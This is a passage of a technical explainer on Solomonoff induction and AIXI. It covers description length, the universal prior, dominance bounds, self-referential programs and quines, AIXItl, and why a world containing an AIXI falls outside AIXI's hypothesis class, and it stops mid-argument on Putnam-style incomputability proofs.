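# Solomonoff induction and AIXI: why incomputability makes self-referential hypotheses expensive to describe

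## What are Solomonoff induction and AIXI?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting the next item in a sequence of data. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI is an idealised agent that uses this kind of prediction to choose the actions that lead to the most reward on average, across all the worlds that a program could simulate. No computer, however fast, can run either one exactly.

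Solomonoff's method measures a hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that generates its predictions. One line of mathematics defines AIXI, but no program generates the actions of an AIXI that acts forever. A hypothesis about a world whose data depend on those actions therefore has infinite length, and AIXI gives it a prior probability (a probability before any data come in) of zero.

A string of bits can be completely defined even if no program can compute it. For example, we can define a string whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. This definition determines every bit, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can print the string.

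Ray Solomonoff published the prediction method in 1964, but his presentation was not fully rigorous. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, credits the exact version to Andrey Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin, who worked it out in 1970 and 1971. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action. He combined Solomonoff's predictor with sequential decision theory, a theory of how an agent should choose over many steps when it already knows the odds. The name AIXI comes from that paper, where the agent is called "AIξ" and the Greek letter xi stands for the predictor. Hutter developed the theory at book length in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). Google DeepMind's textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024) still presents AIXI as "the theoretical gold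 standard for intelligent behavior".

### Program length

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are both defined using a universal machine, a fixed computer that can run every program. It reads a string of bits as its program and writes a string of bits as its output. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine print x. A string of a million zeros has a tiny complexity because a short program can print 0 a million times. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are 2^n strings of n bits but only 2^n − 1 programs with fewer than n bits, which is too few shorter programs to produce every string.

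No string needs a description much longer than the string itself. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the bound K(x) ≤ n + 2 log₂ n, plus a constant, for a string x of n bits. For a million-bit string, the 2 log₂ n term is about 40 bits.

The measure also applies to things other than strings, given a fixed way to write them as bits. For a probability distribution ν, the description length K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that produces its probabilities. If no program produces them, K(ν) is infinite.

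Description lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, but only up to a constant, because any universal machine can simulate any other by first reading a translator program. If the translator that lets machine B run machine A's programs is 200 bits long, then no description needs to be more than 200 bits longer on B than on A. Sterkenburg argues that people take too much comfort from this invariance theorem. The constant is fixed once both machines are fixed, but for any given string one can choose a machine on which its description is as short as one likes. This objection is fair for finite description lengths but does not apply to infinite ones. No translator, however long, can supply a program on one machine for something that has no program on another, so AIXI has zero probability whichever universal machine is chosen.

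### The universal prior

Solomonoff's idea was to feed the machine random bits. Flip a fair coin for each bit of input and let the machine run on whatever comes up. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^−L, so each extra bit halves its chance. The universal prior M(x) is the probability that the resulting output begins with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

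Here |p| is the length of p. The machine must be monotone, meaning that it reads its input in one direction only and can never erase its output. The sum excludes any program that only adds bits to the end of one that already produces x, because counting the same computation repeatedly would make the sum infinite.

The shortest program contributes the most to M(x), so M(x) is at least 2^−K(x). It is also not much larger, because −log₂ M(x) differs from K(x) by at most a term that grows logarithmically with the length of x (*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, 2009).

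To predict the next bit, one divides. The probability that bit b follows x is M(xb)/M(x). Suppose the data so far are 0101, and pretend that only three programs have an output that begins this way:

| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat 01 | 4 bits | 1/16 = 32/512 | 0 |
| 0101, then ones | 7 bits | 1/128 = 4/512 | 1 |
| 0101, then zeros | 9 bits | 1/512 | 0 |

The total weight is 37/512. Programs with a combined weight of 33/512 continue with 0, so the next bit is 0 with probability 33/37, or about 89%. If it is 0, the program that switches to ones drops out of the sum. The remaining two programs output different bits after that, and the probability of a 1 is then 32/33. The predictor learns only by removing programs that output a wrong bit, and the programs' weights never change.

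### Programs that stop producing output

If we add a fourth program, 6 bits long, that prints 0101 and then runs forever without printing anything more, its weight of 8/512 raises M(0101) to 45/512. The two possible continuations, 01010 and 01011, still total 37/512, which is 8/512 less than M(0101), because the new program never prints a fifth bit.

A probability assignment that may lose mass in this way is called a semimeasure. Formally, a semimeasure ν gives the empty string a probability of at most 1 and satisfies ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1) for every string x. An ordinary probability measure is the special case in which both relations are equalities. We can always correct for the lost mass by rescaling the probabilities of the two continuations so that they add up to 1, which gives 33/37 again in the example. Leike and Hutter (2015) describe this as Solomonoff normalization in *On the Computability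 of AIXI*.

There is no general way to identify the stalling programs and exclude them. A program that has printed nothing for a year may still print another bit. However, we can run all programs in parallel for longer and longer, and add each program's weight to a total for x as soon as its output begins with x. This total never decreases, and it converges to M(x). A quantity that a program can approximate from below in this way is called lower semicomputable. The procedure does not make M computable, because we cannot tell how far the total still is from M(x), and no other procedure makes M computable either.

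The same tally leads to a second way of writing M, which will matter more than the first. Think of the random input as arriving in two parts. The first few bits name some machine, and the universal machine then imitates that machine on the coin flips that follow. A machine that runs on coin flips gives each string x some probability of appearing at the start of its output, and this is how noisy worlds come in: a machine can turn fair flips into biased ones. The semimeasures that arise from monotone machines in this way are exactly the lower semicomputable ones. So M is a weighted average of all of them:

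M(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), summed over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν.

The sign ≈ means that the two sides agree up to a constant factor that is the same for every x. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) present the two forms together in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In the second form, each ν is a hypothesis about where the data come from. The hypothesis class is the set of hypotheses with positive prior probability, and here it includes every probability distribution that a program can compute.

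The class even includes the mixture M. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that M is itself lower semicomputable, so it appears as one term in its own sum. Self-reference alone therefore does not exclude something from the class, and AIXI must be excluded for a more specific reason.

Solomonoff induction gives no weight to a hypothesis that no program can generate, because that hypothesis is not in its class. Penalising long programs less harshly would not change this. Wyeth and Hutter note that one can number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on, give the ith a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)) regardless of length, and still get a universal mixture. Sterkenburg goes further and doubts whether the preference for short programs plays any role in the theory, because its guarantees follow from the breadth of the class however one describes the weights.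 On the present question that seems right, since changing the weights cannot add a missing hypothesis to the class.

### Dominance, and what it guarantees

Every term in the mixture is zero or positive. The whole sum is therefore at least as large as any single term in it, which means that for each hypothesis ν in the class and every string x

M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x),

where c is the constant factor between the two forms of M. This property is dominance. M always gives a string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ν gives it, and the fraction does not shrink as the string gets longer.

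Dominance turns into a statement about prediction through log loss. When a predictor gives probability P to the bit that actually occurs, its log loss is −log₂ P, the number of bits of surprise. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, a probability of 1/4 costs two, and certainty in the right answer costs nothing. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so the losses along the way add up to −log₂ of the probability of the string. Taking logarithms in the inequality above gives

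total loss of M ≤ total loss of ν + K(ν) + a constant.

Sterkenburg proves the general version of this bound, in which −log₂ of a hypothesis's prior weight replaces K(ν). The bound holds on every sequence, including ones that ν predicts badly. Suppose the hypothesis "each bit is 1 with probability 0.9" takes 50 bits to describe. Then over a million bits, M's total loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most about 50 bits, or 0.00005 bits per prediction.

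In the toy example, the total loss rises until it reaches the bound. If we ignore the stalling program and the sequence keeps alternating, M falls from 37/512 after 0101 to 33/512 after one more bit and 32/512 after another, then stays there. Since 32/512 is 2^−4, the total loss stops growing at exactly 4 bits, the length of the program that repeats 01.

If the world follows a single program without randomness, the bound also limits the number of mistakes. Each time the predictor gives the true next bit a probability below 1/2, it loses more than one bit. If the program has L bits, the total loss cannot exceed L, so this happens fewer than L times. In a 2003 article, Hutter derives a related limit on the squared errors. If P is the probability that M gives to the true next bit and K is the complexity of the sequence, the sum of (1 − P)² over all time is at most ½ · ln 2 · K. For a sequence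 of complexity 100, that is about 35 over infinitely many predictions.

The comparison with ν needs no assumption about the world, but it guarantees only that M does about as well as the best hypothesis in the class, so M may predict badly if every hypothesis does. A stronger result, that M's predictions converge to the true probabilities, requires the true world to be in the hypothesis class. This requirement is usually called a grain of truth, a name the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave it in 1993. An agent has a grain of truth if its prior gives positive probability to the world it is really in, including any other agents there. Dominance then holds for the true world, and convergence follows from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Meulemans and colleagues stress that the theorem requires little else, so the world may keep changing and the future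 need not resemble the past.

Leike and Hutter consider it a rather weak assumption that the world is in the class, given how large the class is. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption, and one that is hard to assess, since it means that nature only ever produces data that some program could generate. Whether the assumption holds for physics is open to argument, but it fails for a world that contains an AIXI, because such a world is outside the class by construction.

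### From a predictor to an agent

Solomonoff's predictor only observes, while AIXI also takes actions that can change what it observes next. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) describes this interaction as a series of cycles. In cycle k, the agent takes an action aₖ, such as moving a limb, and then receives a percept made up of an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. The reward can be very sparse. For example, a chess player might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can over its lifetime of m cycles.

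An environment can no longer be a program that simply prints data, because the percepts depend on what the agent does. Instead it is a program q that takes the actions as input and returns the percepts:

U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ,

where U is the universal machine. There is one restriction. The program has to produce the percept of each cycle before it reads any later action, so that the future cannot affect the past. A noisy environment is a semimeasure ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), the probability of the percepts e₁…eₜ when the agent takes the actions a₁…aₜ. The double bar separates what the environment generates from what it merely receives.

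AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it averages over all of them, as M does:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ).

The sum runs over all lower semicomputable environments, and w(ν) is again larger for those with shorter descriptions. What remains is planning. The simplest version of AIXI, with the environments written as programs, is the single line from the puzzle at the start:

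aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ 2^(−|q|),

where the last sum covers every program q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. It is best to read the line from the right. The last sum is the universal prior again, now with actions as an input, and it gives the weight of one complete history of percepts. The bracket holds the reward still to come in that history. The alternating operations in front work backwards from the end of the agent's life. Each Σ averages over the percepts that might arrive, each max picks the best action for that moment, and "arg max" at the front returns the action itself instead of its value.

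The order of these operations matters. Suppose only two environments are possible. The first takes 3 bits to describe, and in it button 1 gives a reward of 1 and button 0 gives nothing. The second takes 5 bits, and the rewards are reversed. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the first environment is four times as probable as the second. The agent has two presses. If it starts with button 1 and switches if it gets no reward, it earns 2 in the first environment and 1 in the second, an average of 4/5 · 2 + 1/5 · 1 = 1.8. If it starts with button 0, it can expect only 1.2. If it had to choose both presses in advance, its best option would be to press button 1 twice, for an average of 1.6. The extra 0.2 comes from letting the second choice depend on the first percept, which the alternation of max and Σ allows.

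For any fixed lifetime m, a finite table could in principle list AIXI's action for every possible history. For an unlimited lifetime, Leike and Hutter use discounting, which makes later rewards count for less so that the total stays finite. They show that no program computes the resulting agent's actions, and that in general no program can even produce a sequence of guesses that converges on them. Any agent that can be run, including an approximation of AIXI, has a program and therefore a finite length. Hutter reports that one such approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play TicTacToe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

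Some guarantees that hold for pure prediction also fail when AIXI has to act. Hutter's 2003 article illustrates this with a pair of environments called heaven and hell. In each, the agent's first action sets every later reward to either 1 or 0, but the action that leads to 1 in one environment leads to 0 in the other. No agent can do well in both. AIXI will choose the action that is best in whichever environment has more weight on its particular machine. If the other environment is the true one, AIXI cannot recover, even though its hypothesis class included that environment.

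A second example in the same article quantifies the difference. Only one of a large number N of actions earns a reward, and nothing indicates which one. An agent may have to try nearly all of them, and N is roughly 2^K, where K is the description length of the environment. With K = 20, a predictor would incur about 20 bits of loss in total from its ignorance, while the agent may take a million wrong actions.

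### Actions come from outside

The only length in AIXI's one-line definition is |q|, in the exponent −|q|, where q is a program representing an environment. In U(q, a₁…aₘ), the actions are a separate input, so q doesn't have to generate them and they add nothing to its length.

The simplest environment that Wyeth and Hutter discuss illustrates this. The agent's action is a bit, there are no observations, and the reward equals the action. If the agent chooses its first thousand actions by flipping a coin, the rewards form a random string, and M, which has to account for every bit it predicts, would almost certainly lose about a thousand bits on it. ξ loses far less, because a very short program that copies its input to its output predicts every reward perfectly, whatever the actions are. The total loss for ξ is at most the length of that program plus a constant, however many cycles there are.

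This also means that ξ is not a probability distribution over whole histories. In the copying environment, each of the 2^t possible action sequences leads to its percepts with probability 1, so the "probabilities" of all histories of length t add up to 2^t. An environment does not assign probabilities to the agent's actions, so Leike and Hutter warn against reading it as a joint distribution over actions and percepts.

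AIXI updates its beliefs in the same way. After each cycle, it multiplies the weight of every environment by the probability that environment assigned to the latest percept, then rescales the weights. The action affects the probability each environment assigns to a percept, but the agent's choice of that action is never itself evidence for one environment over another. Hutter's proof that ξ converges to the true environment is the proof for M with the actions included, and the article calls the actions "pure spectators".

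When AIXI is alone with its environment, it can plan over every computable world without needing a program for itself, because its own actions are input to q and it doesn't have to predict them. But if the world contains a second AIXI, that agent's actions are part of the first one's environment. q would have to generate them, and no program can. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that the first agent has no grain of truth, meaning that its hypotheses don't include the true environment, and that its predictions are not guaranteed to converge.

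## What does it cost a computable program to describe itself?

A computable agent that models a world containing itself must model an agent that models the world, and so on, but this circularity adds very little to the length of the world's description. Any program can obtain its own complete text with a fixed number of extra bits, and describing a world that contains the program takes about as many bits as the program and the rest of the world's rules combined. Circularity alone therefore doesn't explain why a world that contains an AIXI has no finite description.

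### Programs that print themselves

A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own text. The obvious attempt is a print instruction followed by the whole text in quotation marks. This fails, as *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) explains, because the program "print Q" is always longer than Q. The solution is to store part of the program as data and use the data twice. Here is a quine in the language Python, adapted from *Universality and quines*:

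```
t = ['print("t =", t)', 'for line in t: print(line)']
print("t =", t)
for line in t: print(line)
```

The first line stores the other two lines in a list named t. The second line prints "t =" and then the list, with its brackets and quotation marks, which reproduces the first line. The third line prints the items in the list without their quotation marks, which reproduces the second and third lines. The instructions are 41 characters long and appear twice, and setting up the list takes 12 more characters. The program avoids an infinite regress because the list doesn't contain a copy of itself.

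### Kleene's recursion theorem

A quine only prints its text. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can do anything else with its text too. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, states the theorem as follows. For every program p with two inputs, there is a program p* with one input such that

p*(d) = p(p*, d) for every input d.

We can therefore write p as if its first input will be the text of the finished program, and the theorem supplies a finished program, p*, for which this is true. If p prints its first input, p* is a quine. If p compares its two inputs, p* recognises its own text.

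The construction needs a specialiser s, which takes the text of a two-input program q and a value v, and returns the text of a one-input program that behaves like q with its first input fixed at v. This is easy to write, because s only has to insert a line that sets the first input to v. The rest takes two steps:

1. Write a program r with r(q, d) = p(s(q, q), d).
2. Let p* be s(r, r).

We can check that this works by running p* on an input d. The definition of s gives p*(d) = r(r, d), which equals p(s(r, r), d) by the definition of r. Since s(r, r) is p*, the result is p(p*, d).

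When p* runs, it first builds a copy of itself and then runs p on the copy. Jones found that building the copy took 20,000 to 40,000 steps for a small p in one very simple language.

The plain construction stores p twice, since p* contains the instructions of p and also, as data, the text of r, which contains them again. For a p of 500 bits, p* would have more than 1,000. We can avoid the doubling by applying the theorem just once, to a loader. The loader reads the text of any program p that follows it, attaches that text to its own, and runs p with the combined text as its first input. Only the loader appears twice, and its length c doesn't depend on p. Any program p can therefore have access to its full text at a total length of |p| + c, as long as the loader can tell where p ends. Jones and three colleagues used a similar idea in a programming language in 1989. The interpreter that runs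 a program already holds the program's text, so it can pass the text on. (The same method works for a machine that asks an oracle questions about itself.)

The size of c depends on the universal machine. In *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, Tromp (2006) designed a language whose programs are bit strings and wrote a 210-bit interpreter for it in the language itself. Tromp compares this with a universal Turing machine by Roger Penrose whose encoding takes 5,495 bits. A loader is not much more than an interpreter with some copying, so c is probably hundreds of bits on a machine like Tromp's and thousands on one like Penrose's.

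### A predictor inside its own hypothesis

Suppose a computable predictor P is 500 bits long, and the world it predicts also runs P. At each step, the world outputs whichever bit P assigns the higher probability. The world's other rules take 40 bits. A program for this world needs those 40 bits, the 500 bits of P, and some instructions that connect the two. It contains one copy of P and runs it like any other subroutine, even though P is also the program trying to predict this world.

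The description length of the hypothesis is therefore at most 540 bits plus a constant. On the machine in *The Limits of Mathematics*, for example, joining two programs into one takes 56 bits. Using that figure for the constant, the description length is at most 596 bits and the prior weight is at least 2^−596. Without the constant, the lower bound on the weight would be 2^−540, or about 3 × 10^−163. Both values are tiny but positive, so dominance applies. If M predicts this world for a million bits, not having the rules in advance adds at most about 0.0006 bits per prediction to its average loss.

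Extra copies of P add little to the length of a hypothesis. A hypothesis describing a world with a thousand copies has to include the text of P only once, plus about 20 bits for the number 1,000 and some instructions for running the copies. If P is built into the universal machine as a single instruction, the whole hypothesis is little more than 40 bits long.

The same reasoning applies to games with several players. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a game's rules and the strategies of a player's opponents are all computable, one machine can simulate them together. From that player's point of view, the opponents are part of a computable environment.

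P can also write down the hypothesis about its own world by getting its own text from the loader and adding the 40 bits of rules. But when P runs the hypothesis to predict what comes next, the simulated world calls P on the same data, and this second P runs the hypothesis again. This repeats forever, so P never outputs a prediction.

### Length and running time

Description length is the number of bits in a program, regardless of how long the program runs. In *2012/tromp* (2012), an entry to the IOCCC, a contest for obscure C programs, Tromp measured how differently program length and running time can grow. The test program is 167 bits long and prints a sequence that marks the prime numbers. It can run directly, inside a 232-bit interpreter, or inside two or more nested interpreters. The table gives the time needed to print the first 210 bits.

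| Nested interpreters | Total length | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 167 bits | 0.043 seconds |
| 1 | 399 bits | 0.191 seconds |
| 2 | 631 bits | 1.9 seconds |
| 3 | 863 bits | 23.5 seconds |
| 4 | 1,095 bits | 293 seconds |

Each layer adds 232 bits but multiplies the running time by between 4 and 12. Four layers make the program less than seven times as long and almost 7,000 times as slow.

A program that simulates its own full run has infinitely many layers of simulation. Suppose it finished after T steps. Simulating those steps one by one would take at least T steps, and using the result would take at least one more, so T would have to be at least T + 1, which is impossible. Jones gives the simplest case, in which p is an interpreter. The theorem then yields a p* that only runs p*, so it loops forever even though its text is finite.

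Sung (2026), in *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain*, concludes more strongly that a program limited to T steps can never decide whether it halts within T steps. This seems too strong, because a program whose only instruction is to print "yes" and stop gives the right answer about itself almost immediately. The T + 1 argument rules out step-by-step simulation, but a program may be able to determine some of its own behaviour from its text without running it.

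The regress can also end if each simulation concerns an earlier time. Suppose the world instead outputs the forecast P made one step before. To predict the next bit, P runs the world from the beginning, and the world calls P on every shorter history. Each of those calls does the same with still shorter histories until none are left. This always finishes, but the number of calls doubles with every bit of data and exceeds a trillion after 40 bits. Storing the old forecasts would avoid nearly all of this work. Jones had a similar problem with a program that computes factorials by interpreting itself. It took exponential time at first, but linear time once the interpreter passed the program its own text and ran the nested calls directly.

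### Programs that simulate each other

Two programs also never halt if each runs the other to the end before it answers. Program A would have to take at least one step more than program B, and B at least one step more than A, which is impossible if both running times are finite.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing an action. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program could simulate its opponent and copy the opponent's action, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

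One solution is to compare the programs' texts instead of running them. A "CliqueBot" cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. This is fast, but two CliqueBots written in slightly different ways will defect against each other.

Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution is to stop simulating at random. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies the result. If two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations will eventually stop and cooperate, and every level above it copies this, so both players cooperate. With ε = 0.05, the chain has 19 simulations on average. The chain ends because each simulation makes its own random choices, so each is a fresh sample of the opponent's behaviour and may not match the opponent's actual run.

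The method fails with three players. Each program now has two opponents to simulate, so with ε = 0.05 every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the number of simulations can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all players the same sequence of random numbers, which sets a maximum depth in advance. Each simulation receives the sequence with some of the first numbers removed, so its own maximum depth is smaller.

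### AIXItl

Time limits are the other obvious way to stop a regress, and they exclude some programs with short descriptions. AIXItl is Hutter's version of AIXI for limited resources, with limits on running time (t) and program length (l). Nate Soares later used it in thought experiments about an agent with a body.

AIXItl searches through policies, which are programs that output an action and an estimate of their future reward in every cycle. Before the first cycle, it checks every possible proof of up to l_P bits and keeps each policy of at most l bits that is proven never to overestimate this reward. In each cycle, it runs all the policies it kept for up to t steps and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. If a policy hasn't finished after t steps, AIXItl stops it and sets its estimate to 0.

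Hutter's theorem says that AIXItl does at least as well as every policy within these limits, judged by the proven estimates. It also gives the costs, up to constant factors:

- The code of AIXItl has a length of order log(l · t · l_P).
- The search for proofs takes l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps, once.
- Each cycle takes 2^l · t steps.

The code is short because the method is always the same and only the three limits need to be written in. With l = 10,000, t = 1,000,000 and l_P = 1,000,000, the limits take 54 bits, but a cycle may take about 10^3016 steps. Doubling l adds one bit to the code and squares the factor 2^l in the step count.

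For a large enough l, AIXItl's own code is short enough to be a candidate in its search but runs for too long. The figure of 2^l · t is an upper bound, since most l-bit strings are not policies with a valid proof. But a single policy that uses all its t steps is enough to push AIXItl's cycle above t. If AIXItl tested a copy of itself, it would stop the copy after t steps and treat it as a policy whose estimated reward is zero.

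A higher time limit would not solve this. An AIXItl with a large enough t would have time to run the original, but its own cycles would take even longer. Hutter suggests that there may be no agent that runs within t steps per cycle and matches every policy with the same limit.

The same article describes another bounded agent, which averages over environments instead of policies, again with limits on length and time. This agent also needs more than t steps per cycle, so an environment that simulates it step by step is too slow to be in the agent's class. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) proposes agents with no time limit on each environment, only a deadline for the whole cycle. These agents can try more programs, but one still couldn't finish simulating a copy of itself that uses the whole cycle.

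AIXI has no such limits, and the exponent −|q| in its definition depends only on a program's length, not its running time. A world that contains an AIXItl and is otherwise computable has a finite program, however slow, so AIXI gives it a positive prior probability.

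## Why is the universal predictor incomputable?

If a predictor is computable, another program can run it and output the opposite of whatever it predicts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this idea in 1963 to prove that no computable method learns every computable pattern. Solomonoff's predictor M learns every computable pattern, so it cannot be computable.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly any body of evidence supports any prediction. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg sets out two conditions that Putnam placed on such a formula. If the data follow a computable pattern, the formula must eventually give the true next bit a probability above 1/2 and keep doing so. The formula must also be computable.

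No method meets both conditions. Take any computable predictor P, and write a program that repeats two steps:

1. Run P on all the bits output so far, to get its probability that the next bit is 1.
2. If this probability is above 1/2, output 0. Otherwise, output 1.

A contrarian world always outputs the bit its predictor P considers less likely, so P gives each bit a probability of at most 1/2. Since P is computable, the sequence is computable too, but P never learns it.

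Laplace's rule is a simple example. After n bits, k of them ones, it gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. This probability starts at 1/2, so the contrarian outputs 1. The probability rises to 2/3, so the contrarian outputs 0, which brings it back to 1/2. The result is 101010…, but Laplace's rule can't detect the alternation because it ignores the order of the bits. A better predictor could detect it, but that predictor's contrarian would output a different sequence.

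A program may only be able to compute P's probability to within some margin, so it can't always tell whether the probability is above 1/2. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, solves this problem by allowing a small error. If the program finds the probability to within 0.01, it can always output a bit to which P assigns a probability of at most 0.51. P then has a log loss of at least 0.97 bits on every prediction, so its total loss grows without bound.

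Dominance limits M's total loss to about L bits on data from an L-bit program. If M were computable, a program of some length L could generate its contrarian world, where the next bit is always the one to which M gives the lower probability. M would lose at least one bit per prediction there, so it would exceed the limit soon after L predictions. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives essentially this proof that M is incomputable.

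Carnap replied that a method needn't learn every computable pattern. He said that no physicist would seriously consider Putnam's example, a law that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Putnam answered that existing scientific methods could establish this law, so a formula meant to reconstruct those methods should be able to as well.

Putnam also thought that scientists escape the argument, because they can keep proposing new hypotheses and use the first one that fits the data. Sterkenburg disagrees, because a program that proposes hypotheses will never propose some computable patterns. If no program can propose them all, the method as a whole isn't computable. The argument therefore applies to every method of prediction, whether or not it uses probabilities.

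### How complex is the sequence that defeats a predictor?

The contrarian program consists of P and a few instructions for reversing its predictions, so it is hardly longer than P. Shane Legg (2006) made this precise in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* for predictors that simply guess the next bit. Every computable predictor of complexity K guesses every bit wrong on some sequence of complexity at most K plus a constant.

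A predictor that eventually learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. If it were much simpler, the sequence that always contradicts its predictions would have complexity below n, so the predictor would have to learn that sequence too. Although a simple predictor can't learn every moderately complex sequence, it can learn some very complex ones. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that begins with a million random bits and continues with zeros.

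Legg also shows that a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits is enough. This predictor contains a number h, the count of programs of up to n bits that print forever. It runs all these programs until h of them have printed enough bits, and then follows one whose output matches the data. For n = 1,000, its length is about 1,021 bits plus a constant. But no program can find h for every n. Legg also proves that for any given consistent system of axioms, there is a threshold, probably around n = 1,000, above which nobody can prove within that system that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n.

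The universal predictor M learns computable sequences of every complexity. A computable predictor that did the same would need a program longer than any finite length, so no such predictor exists.

The sequences that require a complex predictor also take an extremely long time to compute. Legg describes a short predictor that, after n bits of data, runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts with the first one that matches the data. It eventually learns every sequence that some program can print, reaching the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps. The same method works with any faster-growing computable limit. The contrarian sequence for any such predictor must therefore exceed the time limit again and again.

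### Levin's wider class

Levin found a class of hypotheses that contains its own universal mixture. Sterkenburg explains the idea by comparing it with the standard result that no program can list all the computable functions that return a number for every input. Suppose one did, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. The function g(i) = fᵢ(i) + 1 would also be computable and return a number for every input, so it would be in the list as some fⱼ. But then fⱼ(j) would equal fⱼ(j) + 1, which is impossible.

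The contradiction disappears if the list may include functions that return no value for some inputs. The program for fⱼ may then run forever on input j, in which case g(j) has no value either. Such a list is easy to produce because it is a list of all programs.

The same is true of probability distributions. If a program could list exactly the computable measures, it could also compute a mixture of them that would learn every computable pattern. Putnam's argument rules out such a mixture. Levin solved this by listing all the lower semicomputable semimeasures instead. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010), the English version of a 1971 dissertation, contains a general method for making such lists.

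In the simplest case, each hypothesis assigns probabilities to the whole numbers. To list these hypotheses, we go through all programs that print rising estimates of the probabilities and check each new estimate before accepting it. If it would push the program's total above 1, we ignore it and all later estimates from that program. Programs whose totals never exceed 1 are unchanged, so the list is complete. The same method works for strings of bits, with the check ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1).

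This method can't pick out the true measures, because a program can check at any stage that the total has not passed 1 but can't check that it will eventually reach 1. The class therefore has to include semimeasures that lose some of their probability.

Given the list, a program can approximate the weighted sum of all the hypotheses from below, which is why the mixture M belongs to its own hypothesis class. Hutter's 2005 article compares several classes, including the limit computable ones, whose probabilities a program can approximate with estimates that converge but may go up and down:

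| Hypothesis class | Does one member dominate the whole class? |
|---|---|
| Computable measures | No |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasures | Yes, M |
| Limit computable measures | No |

Putnam's argument applies again in the last case, because a limit computable predictor has a limit computable contrarian.

Suppose someone tries to write the contrarian program for M anyway. The program can only estimate M's predictions, and at some point it has to output a bit based on its current estimate. However it decides, its output is a computable sequence, so M will learn to predict it, even though the program was written to contradict M at every step.

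### Data from M and data that depend on M's predictions

Since M is in its own class, the hypothesis that the data come from M has positive prior probability. It also has a very short description, because the program only has to run the universal machine on coin flips. Sterkenburg reports that Levin and Alexander Zvonkin regarded this hypothesis as the weakest assumption one can make about a sequence when nothing else is known about it.

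A world of this kind produces strings with the probabilities M(x) without calculating M(x). In the earlier toy example, four programs have outputs that begin with 0101. If the coin flips have selected one of these four, the next bit is 0 with probability 33/45 and 1 with probability 4/45, and there is no next bit with probability 8/45. The world only runs the program that the coins selected, so it doesn't have to calculate these probabilities.

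A world that reacts to M's predictions has to know the numbers. M's prediction that the next bit is 0 is the ratio M(x0)/M(x). A program can approximate both M(x0) and M(x) from below, but when both numbers rise, the ratio may rise or fall. Suppose it finds the four programs in the following order:

| Program just found | Weight | Estimated probability of 0 after 0101 |
|---|---|---|
| 0101, then ones | 4/512 | 0/4 = 0 |
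| Repeat 01 | 32/512 | 32/36 ≈ 0.889 |
| 0101, then zeros | 1/512 | 33/37 ≈ 0.892 |
| 0101, then nothing | 8/512 | 33/45 ≈ 0.733 |

A contrarian that acted on the first estimate would output 0, while one that waited for the second would output 1. In the real case there are infinitely many programs to find, and the estimate may change again after any length of time. The estimate does converge, so M's predictions are limit computable, but there is no general way to tell how close it is to its limit.

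It is still possible that some cleverer method could approximate the predictions from below. Leike and Hutter were the first to prove that none can, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose that a program can approximate M's predictions from below. Whenever M gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, the program will eventually discover this. We can then build a sequence as follows:

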